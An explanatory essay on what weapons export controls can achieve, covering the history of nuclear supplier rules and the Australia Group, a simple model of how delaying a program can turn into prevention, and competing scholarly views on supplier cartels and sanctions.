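# Delay or Prevention: What Weapons Export Controls Can Realistically Achieve

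## How weapons export controls work, and what delay and prevention mean

An export control legally requires a seller to get a government license before sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad. The United States has controlled nuclear exports since the 1940s, and since the 1980s a group of governments has coordinated similar controls on the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons. A government can keep a weapons program from getting something it needs by refusing a license or by blocking or canceling a sale, which is usually called denial.

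Denial seldom makes a weapon impossible to build. A determined government can often learn to make what it can no longer buy abroad, which is called indigenization. But learning takes time, and some researchers think this delay gives diplomacy and domestic politics a chance to end the program. Others think that suppliers who act together can permanently prevent a government from getting the weapon. Skeptics think controls achieve little or even harden a government's resolve. Most of the evidence comes from nuclear programs, so the nuclear terms and the history of the nuclear rules come first.

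### Fissile material

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and getting it is usually the hardest part of building one. *Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a National Academies chapter from the mid-1980s, called it the "critical and indispensable ingredient" of a nuclear explosive. By then the basic design of a simple fission bomb was common knowledge. According to the chapter, a state with enough material and even modest nuclear experience would not find the rest too difficult, since it would need only a small team of qualified people, a laboratory and easily obtained equipment.

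There are two routes to the material, one of which is enrichment. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Less than one percent is uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb requires, and an enrichment plant raises that share. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, which will not make a bomb, but the operator of a plant that makes reactor fuel can generally modify the plant to make weapons material, or send its product to another plant for further enrichment.

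The other route is reprocessing. Uranium-238 in a running reactor absorbs neutrons, and some of it turns into plutonium. Every reactor that runs on natural or low-enriched uranium therefore makes plutonium, whatever its owner intends. The plutonium stays mixed with leftover uranium and radioactive waste in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. Such a plant can be smaller than an enrichment plant, which is part of its appeal to a country with a small nuclear industry.

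Both kinds of plant have civilian uses, which makes them hard to control. In the 1960s and 1970s energy planners expected uranium to run short and wanted to recycle plutonium as reactor fuel. A buyer could therefore give a legitimate reason for wanting a reprocessing plant, and a seller had a commercial reason to believe it. But the fuel load of one plutonium breeder reactor could contain enough plutonium for 50 weapons, according to the National Academies. The plants were worth controlling because fissile material sets the pace of a weapons program, and in the 1970s few countries sold the means of making it.

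### The treaty rule and the guidelines of 1978

The United States began with total denial. The McMahon Act of 1946 prohibited American exports of nuclear materials, equipment and technology. Four more states nevertheless built nuclear weapons by 1964, without direct American help. President Eisenhower had already reversed the policy in December 1953, when his Atoms for Peace program began offering nuclear technology to countries that promised peaceful use and accepted safeguards. These safeguards were inspections and accounting, which became the job of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) after its founding in 1957.

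The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, turned part of this bargain into law. Article III.2 allows a party to supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, to a state without nuclear weapons only if safeguards cover the material. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how, so a supplier that refuses a safeguarded sale to a treaty member can expect to be accused of breaking its side of the deal.

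From 1971 the main suppliers within the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met as the Zangger Committee to agree which equipment Article III.2 covered. Their list was short and left out anything with ordinary industrial uses. France, a major exporter, had not joined the treaty, and neither had India or Pakistan. A treaty member without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, but a country outside the treaty could buy a safeguarded reactor and also run an uninspected plant.

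In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using items that Canada and the United States had supplied for peaceful purposes. At the time, according to Fred McGoldrick's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls*, France was proposing to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and West Germany contracted to provide sensitive nuclear technology to Brazil. The United States invited the leading suppliers to confidential talks in London. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting there in 1975, forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

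The group, by then 15 governments, had the IAEA publish its guidelines in February 1978. Under them a buyer had to:

- promise not to use the goods for any nuclear explosive,
- accept safeguards on what it bought and guard the material against theft,
- obtain consent before passing sensitive items on to a third country,
- obtain consent before using an imported plant to enrich uranium above 20 percent.

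In the guidelines, sellers promised "restraint" in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology but did not agree to a moratorium. The guidelines were political commitments and had no legal force until each government wrote them into its own licensing rules.

The United States went further on its own. *Public Law 95-242* (1978), the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, made American nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons conditional on full-scope safeguards, which means IAEA safeguards on all of the buyer's peaceful nuclear activities, not only on the American item. The rule, which remains in the U.S. Code under *Additional export criterion and procedures*, applied to export applications filed more than eighteen months after 10 March 1978. The law caused friction with close trading partners such as Japan, Sweden and Switzerland because it changed the terms of existing supply arrangements.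 Canada had a similar rule, but most other suppliers did not. McGoldrick describes how Argentina and Brazil played suppliers against one another and gave lucrative contracts to those that required fewer safeguards.

### A partial crackdown, completed in 1992

Export controls were still incomplete in 1978, according to Ian Stewart's *Finally a functional regime* (2025), an article based on government archives. Stewart argues that the suppliers of the 1970s agreed on a list and some conditions of sale, then stopped meeting before they had dealt with problems they already knew about. The full group met in September 1977 and not again until March 1991.

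According to Stewart, France was the obstacle to an agreement that every supplier would insist on full-scope safeguards, which several governments wanted, including Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. France saw the treaty as discriminatory and would not tie its export policy to it. The Carter administration, in office from January 1977, cared most about reprocessing. It had secured French agreement, at first in private, to cancel the plant for Pakistan, and it moved the wider argument into an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the official in charge of the policy, later told Stewart that this put the matter off.

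Dual-use items, goods with both civilian and weapons uses, were the neglected problem with the largest consequences. British officials called them the "grey area". The best-documented example is the inverter, an electrical device common in factories and elevators. A few high-frequency models can also drive gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. By 1976 the British government knew that Pakistan might be trying to buy some. There were no supplier meetings where it could raise the problem, so the government asked manufacturers to stop sales, brought inverters under its own export control in late 1978, and then approached eleven other governments. It believed that firms in five of those countries made inverters and that firms in the other six might. Some countries agreed to controls in the following years, but coverage stayed uneven.

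Stewart thinks the meetings would probably have become the main forum for stopping such purchases if they had continued. That judgment is counterfactual and rests largely on British files. British officials wanted the meetings to continue, so their papers may make the lapse look more harmful than it seemed in Paris or Washington. The group's own history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), supports his basic chronology, describing the group as inactive between 1978 and 1991, although the guidelines remained in force.

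Suppliers did restrain their exports of complete plants in the 1970s. France, West Germany and the United States announced that they would make no new commitments to export reprocessing technology. McGoldrick, writing more than three decades later, reported that no member had since transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to a state that did not already have such plants. A government that wanted a bomb in 1980 would therefore have found it very hard to buy a whole facility, but easier to buy many of the parts. For the programs of that period, it matters a good deal whether a government was seeking a complete plant or parts.

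The gaps closed after the discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991. France announced that it would join the treaty, and did so in August 1992. At a meeting in Warsaw in the spring of 1992, the suppliers adopted a list of dual-use items and made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new nuclear exports to any state without nuclear weapons. They also agreed to meet every year and to tell one another about refusals, so that a buyer turned down by one country could not simply try another.

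Two exceptions weakened the safeguards condition. It did not apply to existing contracts, and it allowed exports that a supplier considered essential for the safety of an existing plant. Russia later cited both exceptions to justify sales to India, and in 2008 the group exempted India from the condition.

The system still has the form it took then. The guidelines include a "trigger list" of items specially made for nuclear use, whose sale triggers the demand for safeguards, and a dual-use list of equipment that also has other industrial uses. Since 2004 they have also included a "catch-all", which gives governments a basis for stopping unlisted goods that are likely to go to a nuclear weapons program. The group had 48 member governments in 2026. It has no formal secretariat, and each government makes its own licensing decisions, so the strength of the controls depends on the licensing and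 customs work in each exporting country.

### The Australia Group

The counterpart for chemical and biological weapons is the Australia Group. According to the group's *History*, it began after a 1984 United Nations investigation found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had bought some of the precursor chemicals through legitimate trade. Several countries responded with export controls, but these differed from country to country, and buyers soon tried to get around them. At Australia's suggestion, 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985 to make the controls consistent. By the early 1990s the group had added biological agents to its lists, and it later added production equipment.

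The Australia Group works much like the nuclear arrangement. Members agree on common lists and license exports themselves, and they are expected to refuse a license when they fear an item might end up in a weapons program (Arms Control Association, *The Australia Group at a Glance*). Many non-members also use the lists, which Kolja Brockmann regards as de facto international standards in *The Australia Group at 40* (2025). The group has 42 countries and the European Union as members, according to the statement from its June plenary (Australia Group, 2026), where members discussed artificial intelligence among other emerging technologies.

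### Delay and prevention

Export controls delay a weapon if a state acquires it later than it would have without them, and prevent it if they are the reason the state never acquires it. Acquisition here means possessing a working weapon. A state that develops the ability to build one and stops there is hedging. The measured effect of a control depends on the milestone chosen, because a control may hold up the production of fissile material for years but have no effect on the final assembly of a bomb.

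Delay and prevention are defined separately, but a delay can become prevention if the government abandons the program before it produces a weapon. Suppose a program would produce a weapon in year 10 if it could buy freely, and in year 18 if export controls block its purchases. The controls delay the weapon by eight years, and if the government gives up between years 10 and 18, they also prevent it.

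| Government gives up in | Without denial | With denial | Effect of denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 8 | No weapon | No weapon | None on the outcome |
| Year 13 | Weapon from year 10 | No weapon | Prevention |
| Year 20 | Weapon from year 10 | Weapon from year 18 | Delay only |

More generally, let N be the year a government would acquire the weapon without denial, D the year it would acquire it with denial, and Q the year it stops trying. The delay is D − N. If Q falls after N and before D, the delay becomes prevention, because the government gives up before it can acquire the weapon. The controls in the middle row are no stricter than those in the bottom row, and nobody could have told the two cases apart at the time.

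This is why people can describe the same policy as either delay or prevention. The National Academies concluded that technical controls alone "can delay but not prevent" a bomb when a state judges that getting one is in its overriding interest. *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, likewise credited controls with giving other efforts time to work, but not with blocking programs completely. *25 Myths About Export Control*, by the Wisconsin Project, an advocacy group that favors strict controls, lists as a myth the claim that controls will never stop the spread of such weapons. It argues that controls provide the time needed to turn a country away from the bomb. All three describe a delay, but the Wisconsin Project expects the country to give up its program before the delay ends.

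The effect is hard to measure for two reasons. Nobody can observe N, the date on which an unhindered program would have succeeded, so every estimate of delay relies on a counterfactual. Denial can also affect Q, since years of expense and failure may persuade a government to quit sooner, while resentment at being refused may make it hold on longer. The table also assumes that a government would give up in the same year whether or not it already had the weapon, which is doubtful because an arsenal gains supporters once it exists.

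### Denial and other kinds of pressure

Export controls rarely operate alone, and several of the best-known cases also involved other kinds of pressure, such as sanctions. Export controls restrict a program's supplies, whereas sanctions penalize a government in other areas to change its mind. For example, the Symington and Glenn amendments to American foreign aid law cut off economic and military aid to states that delivered or received enrichment or reprocessing technology. Cutting off aid puts pressure on a government but does not take equipment away from its nuclear laboratories.

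Alliance pressure comes from a country's protector, which can threaten to withdraw its troops or its guarantee, or offer firmer protection in return for an end to the program. This pressure is stronger the more the country needs its protector, and it has little effect on a state with no powerful ally. Military attack destroys facilities or removes the government that runs them. Mark Hibbs, in *Strengthening Legitimacy and Political Will for Nuclear Trade Controls* (2013), calls the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 "a war of nonproliferation", and adds that no one confirmed any nuclear weapons there afterwards.

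Denial is most easily confused with alliance pressure. When Washington pressed France to cancel the reprocessing plant it was selling to Pakistan, the result for Pakistan was denial, because the pressure was on the seller. Had Washington instead told Pakistan to cancel the order or lose American protection, that would have been alliance pressure, even though the plant would have gone unbuilt in both cases. A threat to stop fuel deliveries to a country's civilian power reactors is harder to classify. It is a refusal to export, but it works as a sanction, because the fuel is for electricity and the aim is to change a decision about weapons. If a government ends its program after losing both a supplier and the confidence of its protector, only part of the result can be attributed to export controls.

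## The view that controls buy time, and that the time is worth having

In 1994 the US Congress had to renew the Export Administration Act, the law that governed American licensing of dual-use goods. The Cold War was over and exporters wanted looser rules. Several of the clearest arguments for delay come from that debate, and most of the people who made them conceded that controls alone would not stop a government determined to have a weapon.

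The Office of Technology Assessment's report on proposals for the new law took this position, as did Sokolski (1994) in *Proliferation*. Sokolski, who had run a Pentagon office that worked against foreign missile programs, wanted to keep controls because they gave diplomacy and military policy time to work. Gary Milhollin, the director of the Wisconsin Project, told a House committee in *Renewing the Export Administration Act* (1994) that he shared his group's more hopeful view that the delay is long enough to turn a country away from the bomb.

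All three relied on a division of labor that the National Academies had described a decade earlier, in which technical controls withhold the means of building a weapon and political measures give a government reasons not to want one. Japan and West Germany could both have built weapons at short notice in the 1980s, but refrained because they judged that they were better off without them. Critics replied that such judgments can change, so only limits on capability are safe. Supporters of delay can accept that intentions change, because they also change for the better, and a government that changes its mind before it has fissile material has no arsenal to give up.

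### How a leaky control slows a buyer

The Office of Technology Assessment listed five conditions that decide how well controls work:

- how technically demanding the weapon is,
- how advanced the buyer's industry is,
- how widely the necessary goods are available, given their civilian uses,
- how well the exporting countries cooperate,
- how well each of them monitors and enforces its own rules.

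Export controls tend to become less effective over the years even if nobody relaxes them, because the buyer's industry usually improves. Exporting governments can improve their cooperation and enforcement, but they cannot make the weapon harder to build.

Enforcement in 1994 was uneven, but the Office of Technology Assessment argued that controls hampered even buyers who could get around them. Such a buyer has to find a seller willing to break the law, and that seller may be able to supply only a few items when the program needs many. Spare parts and technical help may be unavailable later. The buyer may have to use a more expensive production method, and any illegal purchase that is discovered can alert exporting governments to the whole program.

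Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 fits this description, though it also shows how much equipment can get past controls. Milhollin cited secret Iraqi documents as evidence that controls on dual-use equipment had seriously hampered the weapon designers, who spent time and money making things they could not import. In the same testimony, he described how United Nations inspectors found factories full of Western machines after the war. He concluded that stricter licensing would have slowed Iraq further. That is plausible, but the documents he cited concern the equipment Iraq failed to buy and do not measure how many years it lost.

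Sokolski thought the most important function of a license requirement was to separate legal from illegal trade. His example was Condor II, an advanced ballistic missile project in Argentina with Egyptian and Iraqi customers. Its buyers gave false names and destinations for the goods they ordered in Europe and the United States. Most European countries required a license for missile technology, so officials could stop a shipment once they discovered the lie, and the license applications became a source of intelligence. According to Sokolski, blocking the shipments allowed diplomats to persuade Egypt and Argentina to halt the project. He was describing his own office's work, but the Office of Technology Assessment noted that people often cited Condor as a success. Iraq lost a source of missile technology even though it had not agreed to anything.

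### Where controls work best

The Office of Technology Assessment judged that controls are most likely to succeed against nuclear weapons, because fissile material is difficult and expensive to make. Pakistan had to abandon its attempt to produce plutonium when foreign help ended, and its enrichment program then depended heavily on smuggling, theft and the black market. South Africa needed fewer imports because it devised its own enrichment method, although it too had some secret foreign help. Controls can keep slowing a program after its first weapon, because smaller, lighter and more powerful designs require more technology than a crude first bomb.

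Chemical weapons are harder to control. Denying exports can make it more expensive to produce large quantities of good nerve agent safely, and it may keep some countries from obtaining advanced delivery designs. But rising safety and environmental standards were already leading civilian chemical plants to adopt equipment once reserved for the most toxic compounds. The Office of Technology Assessment expected inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, to make up for some of the lost control.

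It expected least from controls on biological weapons, because food and drug companies everywhere use the basic equipment and raw materials for growing biological agents, and a small facility can produce a large amount. A country refused missile technology could still deliver a weapon by aircraft, but controls could delay its acquisition of accurate, long-range missiles.

The ranking depends on how many ways the buyer has to get around a control. Every nuclear program needs fissile material, which suppliers can restrict, but a biological program needs no comparable material that suppliers could cut off. Delays in nuclear cases are therefore a poor guide to how long controls would delay other kinds of weapons programs.

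### What the time is for

Supporters of delay expect several kinds of change while a program is held up:

- The government may lose interest in the weapon, or lose power. The Office of Technology Assessment thought denial had probably slowed Argentina and Brazil until they were ready to accept non-proliferation commitments.
- Diplomats have longer to negotiate, and allies have longer to offer protection. Joseph Nye of the Carter administration called alliances and security guarantees the most important thing for slowing proliferation in the long run, in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987*.
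- Intelligence agencies have more time to find the program, and more suspicious purchases to follow.
- Suppliers can close gaps in their rules, as they did for dual-use nuclear goods in 1992.
- The civilian reason for buying a sensitive plant may disappear.
- Armed forces can prepare. Sokolski wanted to delay rivals' access to stealth and precision guidance while the United States deployed newer versions.

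This last kind of lead is less useful against a nuclear program, because a bomb built with old technology still works. Milhollin made this point when he criticized a proposal to drop controls on older technology as newer versions appeared. He said Iraq had come close to building a weapon with calutrons, inefficient enrichment machines that the United States had abandoned in the 1940s.

Milhollin also differed from the Office of Technology Assessment about Argentina and Brazil. The office thought denial had kept their nuclear programs slow until the two countries were ready to change course. Milhollin said they gave up nuclear weapons mainly because of the costs the controls imposed. If he is right, denial helped to change the two countries' politics as well as slowing their programs.

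The plutonium boom of the 1970s is the best-documented example of a civilian reason disappearing. The 1973 oil crisis had strengthened fears of a uranium shortage, and forecasters expected some 46 countries to be reprocessing plutonium by 1990, according to Nye (2024) in *The non-proliferation problem*. Nye had worked on a Ford Foundation study that concluded the shortage was exaggerated, since high prices would lead companies to mine more uranium. The Carter administration therefore had reason to think that waiting a few years would weaken the case for plutonium. Diplomatic Courier's *Is Nuclear Proliferation Back* describes the administration's two-year international fuel-cycle study as central to "Carter's strategy to buy time, to slow things down".

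Nye's forecast was right. By the mid-1980s there was a glut of uranium, and the National Academies judged that recycling plutonium in existing reactors was clearly uneconomical. A government that wanted a reprocessing plant could no longer point to an obvious commercial need for one. The glut arose because nuclear power grew much more slowly than planners had expected, largely because of its cost, and not because of diplomacy. Many governments in the study had rejected the American position on plutonium. The policy did discourage some sales until the economics changed. When Nye concluded that slowing proliferation "can make all the difference", he was also judging his own policy.

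### A simple model of what delay is worth

All these hopes depend on something changing before the program succeeds. A short calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose that a program has the same chance, h, of ending in any given year. Its chance of surviving one year is 1 − h. If each year is independent of the others, its chance of surviving T years is 1 − h multiplied by itself T times, or (1 − h)^T. The chance that it ends before it succeeds is then:

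**1 − (1 − h)^T**

Let T be 7 years without denial and 17 years with it, roughly the average times to a first weapon for successful programs begun before and after 1970. The values of h are invented for illustration.

| Annual chance of ending (h) | Ends within 7 years | Ends within 17 years | Gain from delay, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 7% | 16% | 9 |
| 2% | 13% | 29% | 16 |
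| 5% | 30% | 58% | 28 |
| 10% | 52% | 83% | 31 |
| 20% | 79% | 98% | 19 |

With h at 5 percent, ten years of delay raise the chance that the program ends without a weapon from 30 to 58 percent. Only the 28-point increase counts as prevention by denial, because 30 percent of such programs would have ended without a weapon anyway.

If h is zero, delay only postpones the weapon. The gain is also modest when h is very high, since most such programs would collapse within 7 years anyway. For these two values of T, the gain peaks when h is between 8 and 9 percent. Delay is therefore most effective against governments that are ambivalent about the weapon. Policymakers who judge controls only by whether they stop the most determined governments will undervalue them.

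So far denial has changed T but not h. Suppose instead that a government resents being refused and becomes more committed, as critics say happened in South Asia, and h falls from 5 to 2 percent. The chance that the program ends within 17 years is then 29 percent, slightly below the 30 percent chance over 7 years without denial, so the ten-year delay has not made prevention more likely. Denial could also raise h if expense and failure weaken the government's commitment. If h rose to 8 percent, the chance of the program ending within 17 years would be 76 percent.

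If a program has a small annual chance of ending, h, and needs T years to succeed, its chance of ending before it succeeds depends mainly on h multiplied by T. If denial doubles T but also hardens the government's resolve enough to halve h, the two effects roughly cancel. The effect of denial on resolve therefore matters as much as the number of years it adds, although advocates of controls usually discuss only the years.

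Policy can also change h directly. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, compared policies for discouraging weapons programs and found that some prominent coercive ones carried the greatest risk of backfiring, while offers of lasting cooperation had the best prospects. The comparison covers more than export controls, so it cannot be used to set a value for h, but it suggests that the same refusal could have different effects depending on what a government is offered along with it.

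Both of the model's assumptions are doubtful. A constant h ignores elections, coups, wars and the growing temptation to finish a program that is nearly complete. Independence between years means that a government's refusal to quit for ten years has no bearing on whether it quits in the eleventh, but in practice a government that has held out that long is probably more committed than most. Suppose half of all programs have an h of 10 percent and the other half never end. The average h still starts at 5 percent, but the share of programs that end rises only from 26 percent over 7 years to 42 percent over 17. The gain is 16 points instead of 28, because the programs that remain after the first few years are increasingly those that will never end.

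The calculation also leaves out governments that never start a weapons program. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it logical to assume that controls deter some of them but could not estimate how many. Miller (2014) later offered evidence on a related policy, arguing in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that sanctions work mainly by deterring new programs.

### A later or smaller arsenal

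Delay can be valuable even if the government never gives up pursuing the weapon. An arsenal carries a risk of accident, miscalculation, theft or deliberate use every year it exists, so delaying it by ten years avoids ten years of that risk.

The timing of a delay can matter more than its length. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that without export controls, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons before it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and the war to expel it would have been very different. The timing was partly luck, because nobody designed the controls with that invasion in mind, and a delay of the same length could just as well have ended shortly before a war.

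Delaying one country's program may also remove a neighbor's reason for pursuing its own. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting interview, Nye said that West Germany's agreement to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing plants had made Argentina feel it had to keep up. The formula omits this effect because it treats each program separately. Nye later reported a broader version of this argument, that how fast nuclear weapons spread matters as well as how many countries have them, because slower and more predictable change makes it easier to keep the peace.

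Denial may also limit the size of an arsenal. South Africa built six weapons, and the Office of Technology Assessment found it easy to imagine that, with free access to nuclear goods, the country could have built dozens and been more reluctant to dismantle them. If that is right, denial made South Africa more likely to give up its weapons even after it had built them. But this is conjecture, and a government's reasons for keeping an arsenal may have little to do with the arsenal's size.

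### The cost of controls

Controls also impose a cost on exporters, which is hard to measure but seems small for the economy as a whole. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, American firms applied in 1992 for individual licenses to export goods worth $23.9 billion, or 3.7 percent of all American exports, and the government denied licenses for $812 million, about 0.1 percent of all exports. Milhollin used nearly identical figures to argue that the effect on jobs was microscopic. But firms also lose customers who will not wait for a license, and avoid some sales because they expect a refusal. An industry survey of 42 large exporters found that the average firm had 24 employees working on licensing and compliance and spent $1.3 million a year on them. The economist J. David Richardson estimated that controls and trade sanctions may have cost the country $20 billion to $30 billion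 in exports in 1993, but much of this came from Cold War restrictions, and he could not isolate the share due to non-proliferation. Controls can also strain diplomatic relations, because some officials in developing countries believed that the real purpose was to hold back their civilian industries. The American record on chemical and biological items gives that belief little support, since the Commerce Department approved 1,483 licenses for them in 1992 and denied 24. Controls are politically difficult because a few firms bear most of the cost immediately, while the benefit is spread across the whole country and may take years to appear.

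## The view that controls can prevent acquisition when suppliers act together

Only ten states have acquired nuclear weapons. Supporters of delay say the number is low partly because some governments changed their minds while denial slowed them down. Two political scientists, Eliza Gheorghe and Nicholas Miller, give policy more credit. Gheorghe argues that the great powers closed the market in which most governments would have bought the means to build a bomb. Miller argues that the threat of American sanctions kept many governments from starting a program.

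### How suppliers can close the nuclear market

In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Gheorghe starts from a supplier's fear of losing a contract. A country can afford only a few nuclear plants, so every sale by one supplier is a loss for the others, and the buyer can exploit this by inviting rival bids. A buyer that plays off four suppliers at a time can form 210 different groups of bidders when ten suppliers are available, but only five when there are five. Even a supplier negotiating alone knows the buyer could go elsewhere.

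Competition among suppliers lowers the price, which leaves the buyer more money for a military program. It also leads suppliers to offer better goods, such as larger reactors, which produce more spent fuel from which to extract plutonium. Suppliers relax their conditions too, because a supplier that insists on strict inspections may lose the contract to a more lenient competitor.

The great powers, which Gheorghe calls "thwarters", want to stop this. Their best tool is a cartel, a group of suppliers that all apply the same rules. Members agree to demand full-scope safeguards and, with rare exceptions, not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to states that lack them. They can still compete to sell reactors, because a state with reactors but neither kind of plant cannot produce fissile material. Gheorghe thinks other kinds of pressure are likely to fail without a cartel. A government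 under sanctions can still buy an enrichment plant from a willing supplier, and a government that loses a plant to bombing can buy another.

Whether the great powers can run a cartel depends on how many of them there are and how intensely they compete over security. A single dominant power has nobody to coordinate with and can put heavy pressure on suppliers. Two powers can each police their own allies. With three or more, agreement is harder and rule-breakers have less to fear. Gheorghe derives five predictions:

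| Great powers | Rivalry | Control of the market | Spread of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | Intense | Very weak | Sharp rise |
| Two | Intense | Weak | Steep growth |
| Three or more | Mild | Limited | Moderate rise |
| Two | Mild | Strong | Slowdown |
| One | None | Very strong | Leveling off |

### The evidence from nuclear trade

To test the theory, Gheorghe used twenty archives and sources in eight languages to identify who had supplied each of the world's 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. She then compared the number of suppliers and sales with the number of states that had nuclear weapons or wanted the ability to build them. Seven states acquired weapons between 1945 and 1974, when the superpowers were bitter rivals, and two more did so between 1975 and 1990, when she considers the rivalry milder. From 1991 to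 2014, under American dominance, North Korea acquired weapons and South Africa gave them up. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after the Nuclear Suppliers Group formed.

New nuclear states have clearly become rarer over the long run, but it is less clear that the decline began in 1975. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons in the 30 years before then, or about one every four years. At that rate, the next 16 years would have brought between three and four more on average. They brought two, and chance alone would produce two or fewer in over a quarter of such periods. The first seven include the United States and Britain, which Gheorghe leaves off her list of states whose weapons programs the market helped. Without those two, the rate was one new state every six years before 1975 and one every eight years from 1975 to 1990. The steep drop came after 1990, by which time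 suppliers had tightened their rules and the Cold War had ended. Either change could have reduced the number.

Her case studies are better evidence of how the market worked. India bought nuclear technology in an open market. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who ran its atomic energy program, accepted an invitation to Moscow just as the United States was arranging to set up a reactor near Bombay, and Indian officials would neither confirm nor deny that they had a Soviet offer. India also let Britain know that it was negotiating with France, and got a better reactor design from Britain on looser terms. It refused international safeguards on its imports. The plutonium for its 1974 test came from a Canadian reactor and a reprocessing plant that used American technology.

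Her example of a buyer that the great powers shut out is South Korea, which tried to buy a French reprocessing plant as the suppliers' group was forming.

Romania bought in both kinds of market. In 1967 its prime minister told Soviet leaders that Romania had no plans to build nuclear weapons because it could not, but probably would if it could. The Soviet Union offered a power reactor on condition that Romania return the spent fuel. Romania instead negotiated with at least six Western governments. Canada agreed to supply five reactors of a type that makes more plutonium than the Soviet design, and an American company supplied a research reactor. In 1978 a French firm sold Romania hot cells, shielded chambers in which technicians can separate plutonium from spent fuel, at a lower price and with lighter inspections than the American competitor had offered.

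That sale took place in the year the suppliers published their guidelines. But Romania then stopped buying nuclear technology from the West because its leaders feared inspections of their entire nuclear program. Its scientists extracted some plutonium in the hot cells in 1985, a small step toward a weapons option. After the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was overthrown in 1989, Romania turned to a purely civilian program.

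Gheorghe credits the cartel for this outcome because Romania could not have built a full reprocessing plant without foreign help. The revolution explains the decision to stop at least as well. Both explanations could be true if denial kept Romania from finishing before its government fell, so that delay turned into prevention.

### Deterring programs before they start

Miller focuses on penalties, which can work even where a government could get the equipment. Leaders consider the likely penalties before they begin a weapons program. If they depend heavily on the United States and expect it to cut off trade, aid or military support, many will decide not to begin. Those who begin anyway mostly have little to lose, so the sanctions Washington then imposes usually fail. Counting only imposed sanctions therefore misses most of the cases in which the threat of sanctions worked.

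Suppose twenty governments are tempted to build nuclear weapons, and fifteen of them depend on the United States while five do not. The threat of sanctions deters twelve of the fifteen. The other eight governments start programs, and sanctions later stop one of them. Counting only the cases where sanctions were imposed would show one success in eight, although the policy stopped thirteen of the twenty governments.

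Miller tested the argument with data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and his own record of American nonproliferation sanctions. He dated the credible threat of sanctions to the late 1970s, after Congress had written them into law. He found that from then on sanctions deterred new weapons programs but did not halt those already under way. Only insulated, inward-looking governments went on to pursue weapons. In his dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, he attributed the sharp decline in the number of states interested in the bomb largely to this threat.

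He later extended the work into a book, *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), which Saunders, Coe and colleagues reviewed in *Roundtable XI-9* (2019). By the book's count, sanctions succeeded in only three of 22 cases once a program had begun. One of the reviewers, Matthew Fuhrmann, compares judging sanctions by these cases to judging a speed limit by the number of tickets written while ignoring the drivers who slow down. Imposed sanctions can still work if they come as a surprise, as they did for South Korea and Taiwan, which had started their programs before Congress passed the sanctions laws.

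Deterrence of this kind does prevent acquisition, but through sanctions. Export controls at most assist, though they may assist a good deal. If denial stretches a program from 7 years to 17, a government that starts one has to expect ten more years of sanctions and risk of discovery.

### What prevention requires

Gheorghe's argument requires that only a few countries can supply enrichment or reprocessing plants and that all of them refuse, since one willing seller is enough to make the others' refusal ineffective. Miller's argument requires a target that depends on the United States and believes its threat of sanctions. Sanctions could therefore deter governments that depend on the United States, while a supplier cartel could stop those that don't. The hardest case for both policies is a government that doesn't depend on the United States and finds a supplier outside the cartel, as North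 Korea did.

Critics can reply that suppliers have rarely been united. They did not meet as a full group in the 1980s. Jayita Sarkar, another reviewer in the roundtable, points out that the United States struggled to control nuclear trade throughout the 1970s and 1980s. This is hard to reconcile with Gheorghe's description of the group as a highly effective cartel from the start.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because her trade figures cover sales of entire facilities and leave out components, which remained easier to buy. The record therefore supports the claim that suppliers can close the market for whole plants, which is much narrower than the claim that they can close every route to a bomb.

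The superpowers also cooperated on enforcement when they agreed on little else. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2017) describes how a West German exporter used false declarations to send India and Pakistan Soviet heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium. Washington and Moscow pursued the case together. The Soviet Union then cracked down on officials in Ukraine who had been shipping heavy water in quantities just under the 1,000-kilogram threshold for controls.

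Smuggling is a more serious problem for the theory. Iran and North Korea both obtained Pakistani enrichment technology, which Pakistan's government blamed on the network of the engineer A.Q. Khan. Gheorghe answers that these exceptions show how well the cartel worked, because the two states could buy nowhere else and few other buyers dared to follow them. She is right that the black market never replaced the legal one. But only three states have acquired nuclear weapons since 1975, and all three got around the closed market. Pakistan bought parts, South Africa devised its own enrichment process, and North Korea's 2006 test, its first, used plutonium it had produced at home. The closed market seems at most to have delayed governments this determined.

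Both arguments also have trouble with states that never tried, because many of them may never have wanted the weapon. In the invented example above, the figures would be the same if the twelve "deterred" governments had lacked interest. Miller responds by comparing periods and degrees of dependence. If dependent states held back only because American protection made them feel safe, they should have done so before the 1970s laws as well as after them. His models separate the years before and after 1976, and the link between dependence and restraint in the later years holds whether or not the models account for membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

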